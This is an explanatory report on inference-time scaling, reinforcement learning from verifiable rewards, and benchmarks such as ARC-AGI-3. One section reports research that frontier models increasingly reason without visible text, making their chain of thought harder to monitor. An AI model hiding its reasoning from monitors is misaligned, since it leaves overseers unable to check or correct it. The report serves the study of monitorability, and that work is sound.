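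So most of the progress came from solving harder tasks, and solving them more often, rather than from using fewer tokens. Scores at a single small budget are therefore misleading, since a newer model may need a large budget before its advantage shows. Published scores are also hard to interpret because the budget is often omitted. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report how these benchmarks were run, and 42 gave no token limit.

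Newer models also benefit less from fresh starts. The team compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. At the full budget, splitting raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split, perhaps because a short run can end before making progress on a hard problem. Ten runs started to beat one at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath.

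### Exchange rates between training and inference

Another way to express the value of inference compute is to ask how much more training would have produced the same improvement. Forethought's 2025 paper, by Toby Ord, offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute.

Earlier research found that ten times the inference compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pre-training compute. If the gain is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference compute should perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

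Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this exchange rate on published benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens to score 70%, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would make the coefficient 1/1.4, or 0.71, almost exactly Ord's figure. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which makes the coefficient about 0.86. Both values are within the range Ord started from, so the results support the rough size of the exchange rate but not a precise value.

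A related measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match an improvement from some other source. Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold gain for early reasoning models over models of similar scale without reasoning, on three science and mathematics benchmarks. If reasoning multiplies the number of tokens by ten, as Artificial Analysis roughly estimated, Ord's formula predicts a gain of only 10^0.7, or about five, from the extra tokens alone. The rest may come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to use its tokens better, or from the choice of benchmarks, since all three suit step-by-step work.

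The same tradeoff appears within a single developer's range of models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model at a high reasoning setting can match a larger one at a low setting, though it uses more inference compute.

Both measures are unreliable when performance plateaus. On HealthBench, models used 625 times as many tokens and gained a third of a point. The formula predicts that this increase, 2.8 orders of magnitude, would improve performance as much as about 90 times the training compute. The benchmark's automatic grader may not recognise better answers, which could explain part of the gap. But Ord also expected plateaus, and warned that a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the inference compute.

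In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores flatten as inference compute increases in every half-year period, and models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget. A small model therefore cannot match a large one just by running longer. On a plot, the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same score form a rough L. Near the corner, the two can replace each other. Along either arm, adding more of one no longer reduces how much of the other is needed.

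How much each extra token helps also depends on the task and the model. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and trained the larger with nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared how their scores rose as their reasoning settings went from low to high. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks, so on hard tasks, where people would most want to replace training with extra inference, it is a poor substitute. Snell and colleagues had found the same with much older models.

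An exchange rate also goes out of date. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has mostly grown over time, while the gain per extra token shows no consistent trend. A rate measured on one generation of models could therefore underestimate what the next can do with a very large inference budget. This matters for laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute.

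### Which tasks benefit

According to Ord, extra inference helps most when a program can check the answer or when the task has many steps. Ord also suggests looking at how people do the task. If they work through it methodically or need a long time, a model will probably benefit from thinking longer too.

McFadyen and colleagues similarly suggest that their results arise because extra tokens help when the task gives the model something useful to do with them. In a hacking challenge, a model can try an attack, see it fail and try another. In mathematics, it can often check a proposed answer with a short program. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and couldn't look anything up, so a model that didn't know a medical fact was unlikely to discover it by thinking. McFadyen and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the flat curve, along with problems in the grading or the harness.

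Humanity's Last Exam fits this explanation less neatly. It also tests specialist knowledge, and the models again had no tools, yet the larger budget added 12 points. Much of that gain depended on feedback, since the larger budget added 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without it. A model that knows its last answer was wrong can rule it out and guess again, and successful runs sometimes took a dozen attempts. People who need a model to answer such questions usually don't know the answers themselves, so they can't give this feedback and could expect a smaller gain.

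In programming, by contrast, feedback is often available because developers write tests for their code. But on SWE-Bench Pro, the models got 90% of the benefit of repeated answers within their first three or four submissions. Feedback added only about three points to that benefit, compared with 16 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Working step by step helps with tasks well beyond mathematics and code. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), from Microsoft Research, compared nine models on problems that included planning calendars, finding routes and reasoning about space, and found that every kind of task it tested could benefit. The AISI results suggest that whether millions more tokens would keep helping depends in large part on tools and feedback.

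### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Accuracy sometimes falls as reasoning gets longer, an effect researchers call inverse scaling. The AISI curves can't show it, because a correct answer still counts whatever the model does next. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first answer or only the last, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Success rates didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working solution kept it.

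A model's accuracy can also fall if it reasons for too long in a single call, even when more compute spread over many calls would still help. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, which is where McFadyen and colleagues capped each call. But the same models kept improving far beyond 16,000 tokens in total when they could submit answers and start again over many calls.

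Long chains are most fragile when every step depends on the one before. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested 12 models on tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, like the shuffled cups in the first section. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% at somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, a model that reached 50% at 25 steps would be making a mistake on about 2.7% of them:

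(1 − 0.027)²⁵ ≈ 0.50.

At 50 steps it would be right about 25% of the time. In Yiu's own error model, accuracy falls faster than that, because the chance of a mistake grows as the chain gets longer.

This is consistent with the proof that written steps let a transformer solve serial problems, because Yiu measured what trained models do, not what they could do in principle. Yiu thinks the weakness lies in the architecture, partly because further training on reasoning traces of the best length improved accuracy by less than three points. On a test of permutations, though, models that could use tools scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone. A coding agent can write a short program to do the tracking, so the limit matters much less inside a harness.

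Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of published results also shows scores declining after a peak, and in most periods the model that used the most tokens did not have the best score. This is weaker evidence of inverse scaling because it compares different models. Some may use more tokens because they are worse at the task, in which case the longer reasoning did not cause their low scores.

### Reasoning without visible text

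All the measurements so far count tokens, which assumes that a model's extra thinking appears as text. By late 2026 that assumption had become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Architecture may be one reason extra inference compute stops helping. A looped transformer runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can carry out more steps in sequence without writing anything down. Extra loops can do harm, as extra text can. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results or undo a finished solution. Liu's remedy is a connection that learns which earlier results to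 keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a model of only seven million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving past 20,000 steps. The model is a specialised puzzle solver, but it shows that inference compute can grow greatly without producing a reasoning trace.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used looping in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. The same week, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had noticed Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text, even on hard competition mathematics. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the change to models becoming more intelligent rather than to their architecture.

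Two months later, OpenAI published a study, with Korbak among its co-authors, that found a role for both. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without visible text, and that so does lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

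perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower values. Since lowering perplexity is what pre-training does, the ability to reason silently should keep growing as developers pre-train better models, with or without loops. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two.

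Looping may also shorten written reasoning less than its critics fear. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) raised the number of loops from four to eight in two looped models from the Ouro family. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much reasoning as before. But the experiment only changed a setting on models that were already trained, so it can't rule out that a developer could train a looped model to write less.

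Written reasoning still adds a great deal. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in the time it would take a person, that a model can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. That length has doubled roughly once a year. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that it doubled every 182 days for software agents that could write out their reasoning. Over two years, the length would grow about fourfold without written reasoning and about 16-fold with it. This comparison is only approximate, because the two figures come from different kinds of task and some of the Redwood questions test recall of facts. Redwood Research nevertheless concludes that most of the gains since GPT-4 came from reasoning that models write out.

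Reasoning models therefore now differ from other models in degree. A strong model may now solve at once problems that an older model needed a long reasoning trace to solve. The same model may also either answer at once or reason first. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models decide for each request whether to think.

This also complicates measurement. Scores with reasoning switched off used to show roughly what a model could do with little inference compute, but they now partly reflect silent reasoning. If a model can change its number of loops, two runs with the same number of tokens can use very different amounts of computation. Evaluators who want to compare such a model with an ordinary one at equal compute will have to count FLOP as well as tokens.

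## Does reasoning training create new abilities or draw out ones already there?

A model learns from RLVR only on problems it already solves some of the time, so the training might make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is roughly what happens. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and several groups have since tried to qualify or overturn its result.

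### What happens after many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared models' pass@k before and after RLVR. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model even when k, the number of attempts, is very large. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME. The largest k was 128 on most of these benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images.

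The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On a set of technical problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training. These are its scores on competition problems that it had not trained on:

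| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in the one-attempt score came in the first 150 training steps. The next 300 steps raised that score by about three points but lowered the 256-attempt score by more than four. One exception to the pattern is MATH500, an easier benchmark, where the model after 150 steps still scored slightly higher than its base model at 256 attempts (97.2% versus 96.2%).

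The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of them.

Two later papers found something similar at the level of individual problems and tokens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models token by token. The tokens that training promoted ranked second, on average, in the base model's predictions, and the changes fell at a few points where those predictions were uncertain.

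### How a better model can fall behind

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and the other two never. With one attempt, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. With k attempts the scores are

base: 1 − 0.98^k

trained: 0.8 × (1 − 0.4^k).

With 10 attempts (k = 10), the trained model scores about 80%, its maximum, while the base model scores 18%. Their scores are equal at around 80 attempts. At k = 256, the base model scores about 99%, while the trained model is still at about 80%.

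Almost anyone would rather use the trained model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that a model has any chance of solving. The paper proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen fraction of attempts. In the example, the trained model can solve eight problems and the base model none if that fraction is half, but the base model can solve all ten if it is 1%.

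It is less obvious why training would lose the other two problems. Part of the reason is that a model with a 2% success rate on a problem fails all 16 attempts in a group about 72% of the time, which gives it nothing to learn from on that problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters. Training also makes a model's answers less varied, but this can't be the whole explanation. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model sample more randomly to match the variety of its base model, it still fell behind the base model at large k.

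### Are the base models' solutions real?

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A high AIME score with that many attempts is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model can solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues knew this, so they read solutions by hand. They checked 25 school word problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. On the AIME, they found sound solutions to five of six such problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion. The curves crossed there too, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of program tests by guessing.

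*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a second model approves the reasoning behind it. Using this measure, it argued that RLVR does promote correct reasoning.

The argument depends on the judge noticing bad reasoning, but Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that it mostly doesn't. They took 720 correct solutions and damaged them in controlled ways. When they changed a number in the middle of a solution, three judge models approved it about as often as the intact version, more than 90% of the time. When they changed only the final answer, approval fell to 18% for one judge and 34% for another, but the judge used in the original study still approved 71%.

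Requiring a judge's approval lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family that Yue and colleagues mainly used, but by only 4.1 points for newer models. Something in the older models' solutions evidently leads the judges to reject more of them. But the judges also miss planted errors, so their rejections are poor evidence that the base models were guessing.

Correct answers from trained models don't guarantee good reasoning either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces short at different points to see how early the answer was fixed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, and on 19 of them the written reasoning mattered less to the answer after RLVR than before. Where the reasoning ended up mattering very little, training the model to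 answer directly worked about as well. Some of the gain from RLVR may therefore have little to do with reasoning, whether new or old.

### Training that moves the limit

If a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, one remedy is to give it solutions to a few of them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The smaller model trained on the solutions, then went through a round of RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeated this cycle three times.

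Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts. In total, 350 problems remained unsolved, so the trained models must also have failed 38 that the base models had solved.

This shows that training can raise the limit at large k, but it isn't clear that reinforcement learning was responsible. The worked solutions came from a stronger model, and the study didn't test a model trained on those solutions alone. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models had already learned from R1's reasoning traces, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. A tight token limit could cause this by cutting answers off. Taşaltı and colleagues found that raising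 the limit from about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens increased pass@64 on the 2026 AIME from 40% to 97% for two newer models. If something similar happened here, part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the token limit.

The average for ordinary RLVR also combines large gains and large losses. It raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37%, more than the curriculum did, and cut a Llama model's score on MATH500 from 74% to 55%. So the crossover is common, but RLVR doesn't always produce it. Longer training may also help. *BroRL* (2025) cites an earlier project, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve, and argues for many more attempts per problem during training.

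Tool use may be another exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. On 100 of these, the base model led 36% to 34% with one attempt per question, but the trained model led 81% to 77% with 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse pattern in mathematics.

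The difference comes from six questions, five solved only by the trained model and one only by the base model. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would turn up about a fifth of the time. Zhai and colleagues found that the trained model used much the same range of search strategies as before training, and favoured those that tended to lead to correct answers. That is close to Yue and colleagues' account of what RLVR does, even though the two studies' curves show opposite results.

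### Short steps and long chains

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a more basic reason to think that reliability can turn into new ability. Suppose a task takes five steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024,

or about one in 400. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes

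0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168,

or about one in six. Training has only improved steps that the model could already do, yet the model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it fairly often.

Wang and colleagues treat the first of these models as unable to do the task. But a model with a 0.24% success rate would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time, so the base model could already do the task by Yue and colleagues' standard. The case for a new ability is stronger with longer chains. With ten steps, the same improvement takes the model from one success in about 170,000 attempts to one in 35. It seems a stretch to say the ability was latent in the first model, since hardly anyone would pay for 170,000 attempts at one problem.

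To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps in four invented symbol systems, then tested them on tasks of two to five steps. One system used directions written in a cipher, where moving forward "ad" and then back "ef" puts you "ec" behind where you started. The base models had failed some of the tasks in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved 22.6% of those tasks at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was about 60%.

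This is good evidence that practice on easy steps carries over to longer tasks. It is weaker evidence that the base models could not do those tasks at all, because a model with a true success rate of up to about 2% could still fail 128 times in a row. Some of these tasks may have been like the eight problems in the earlier example, where training raised the success rate from 2% to 60%. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single steps they had previously done well, which could explain why trained models fail some problems at large k that their base models solve.

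Much of the dispute is therefore about how often a model must solve a problem to count as able to solve it. The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary RLVR mostly makes small models far more likely to produce solutions already within their reach in mathematics and programming. It doesn't support the stronger view that reinforcement learning can never extend that reach.

### Do results on small models carry over?

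Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the models in the replies by Cai, Zhai, Wang and their colleagues had 12 billion or fewer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was about 20 times the size of the 32-billion-parameter model and was trained for much longer. Its training covered about 5.3 million answers, compared with roughly 460,000 for the run in the table above, and its final limit on answer length was eight times as high.

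It is unclear whether a stronger base model makes RLVR more likely to create new abilities or to draw out existing ones. A stronger model has more latent ability to draw out, but it also occasionally solves harder problems, which gives RLVR more to build on. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 kept falling as training went on, but ProRL reported that longer training helped. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RLVR at a larger scale would overtake the base model.

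In the AISI experiments on frontier models, each new generation solved more tasks over ten long runs, so the limit of what models can do with many attempts has been rising. This is only a hint about the effect of reasoning training, because developers were also improving their base models over the same period and we can't separate the two effects from these results.

### What this means for someone with a base model

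If reasoning training mostly draws out latent ability, the main obstacle to building a reasoning model is getting a strong base model. Anyone who has one could add reasoning at modest cost, as DeepSeek did with V3-Base for $294,000. The cost may fall further. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* proposes a method that needs only a small set of the base model's own attempts and trains only on the few points where its predictions are uncertain. A developer that publishes a base model would in effect also be publishing the reasoning model that others can make from it, at least for tasks that a program can check.

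Today's training also may not draw out everything a published model can do. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 7-billion-parameter model. After training with any of them, the model's score with one attempt per problem was still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. A better algorithm could close some of that gap years after the developer put the weights online, and the developer could not take them back.

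If training instead creates abilities, a developer's long training runs and private problem sets might give it an advantage that doesn't come with the base model. But the experiments that support this view were small too. Cai and colleagues needed at most 43 worked solutions per round, and Wang and colleagues needed 100 training steps on simple exercises. So small models seem to need little training on either view. It is unknown whether frontier abilities can be added with as little.

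Someone with access to a stronger model may not need reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's reasoning traces, and it clearly beat its base model at every k.

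## What do tests of unfamiliar problems show?

The mathematics and programming problems in most benchmarks resemble the ones that reasoning models train on, so a high score may reflect a lot of practice. A better test of general ability would use problems that nobody has prepared the model for. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests based on a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. AI systems have now scored above 95% on all three versions, and they reached that score on the third less than six months after its release.

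### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

In that paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with enough data can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. For one task and one level of skill, and leaving out several weights, the formula is roughly

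intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the practice it has had since. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same score, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

ARC-AGI puzzles require very little prior knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black background. In the second grid of each pair, every black area that green completely encloses has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in their border are still black. Most people see the rule quickly. Other puzzles have different rules, so remembering this one helps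 little with them.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 preview

Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50%.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. With six samples per puzzle, it scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The model's score rose about five points for each tenfold increase in compute, close to what AISI later found on Humanity's Last Exam.

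Chollet thought the result marked a real change in what language models could do. In Chollet's account, an ordinary language model is a store of small programs. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the closest program and runs it. This fails when a puzzle needs a program that isn't in the store. o3 seemed to search through many chains of thought until it found a way to combine what it knew into a procedure for the puzzle. Chollet guessed that a second model guided the search, and believed that o3 relied on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, published a month later, learned to reason without either.

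### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but more complicated rules. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it, even with a lot of compute. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 had scored 3%. The comparison with the earlier scores isn't exact, because the o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the preview.

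Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best result in the 2025 competition as 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had measured 37.6% for the best commercial model, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system using a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a rule, tests it on the example pairs and revises it, reached 54%, at $30 per puzzle. Although the examples don't prove that a rule is right, they eliminate many wrong ones, which gives the model some of the feedback that makes extra inference compute useful in programming.

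ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These scores are so close to 100% that the test can no longer separate the best models by much.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions at each step. The model is not told what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win. It has to find out by acting, then use what it learns on later levels.

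The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A model that finishes every level but wastes moves therefore gets less than 100%. The baseline is demanding enough that the average human tester scored 48%, according to OpenAI's estimate from the game logs.

Frontier models scored at most 0.51% at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and attributed the low scores to recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI followed up with its newer GPT-5.6 Sol and found that much of the model's confusion came from the test software.

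### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways in which the official harness made a model lose information. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, including the model's early observations.

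OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. Some coverage compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for Opus 5, but Opus 5 had played the unpublished games. Sol had scored only 7.8% on those with the official harness.

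ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. The choice makes a large difference:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
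| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the rest from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in November, and Faisal reported it as 81.2% in December. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's results table. The table doesn't label the harness, but its figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

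The adapter also reduced costs. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and the whole test cost $18,817. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, and the test cost $26,098. Lowering the reasoning effort to medium with the standard harness reduced the score to 38.6% and raised the cost to $48,090, because Astra took more actions and each one required another call to the model.

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. That run would have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of the game presumably explains much of the gain. Astra may also have been reasoning silently.

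According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's view of the dispute is that a setting is fair if the developer offers it to all its customers and didn't design it for the test. He considers software that contains knowledge of the games unfair. He accepts that comparisons will be less equal if companies use different settings, but only if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

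That seems the right rule for judging how a model handles an unfamiliar problem. The adapter lets the model keep what it has found out but gives it no hints about the game, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions. However, the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two setups, so it greatly exaggerates how much better the newer model is.

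A more elaborate harness can raise scores further. Zeng and colleagues built one, called Schema, that has the model write down a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% with the official harness. Part of that gain came because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result, which is possible only if something outside the model keeps score. But the model evidently already had most of the ability needed to win these games, even though it had done badly with the official harness.

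### The 2026 competition

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced the results of that year's competition. According to Faisal, four teams scored more than 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. All the winning systems are open source and run offline. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%, from the team Tufa Labs.

These scores matter for access control because the systems don't depend on a developer's servers. One strong entry, described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), ran on four L4 chips, a modest type of Nvidia data-centre processor. It used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, which would take up 176 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised parts and stored most of the others at three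 bits per parameter. At that precision, even the full model would take up only about 66 gigabytes.

In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2, several agents wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent inspected and revised the results. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent kept files of rules it had confirmed, ideas it had ruled out and scripts it could reuse. The system scored 87.2% and 75.6% respectively on the competition's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many improvements combined, including reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents' own work. Repeating them therefore requires considerable engineering skill as well as the downloaded model.

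### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. They tested several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

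On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

Critics replied that some of the failures came from the test. Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. A tower of n disks takes

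2ⁿ − 1

moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, models could write one.

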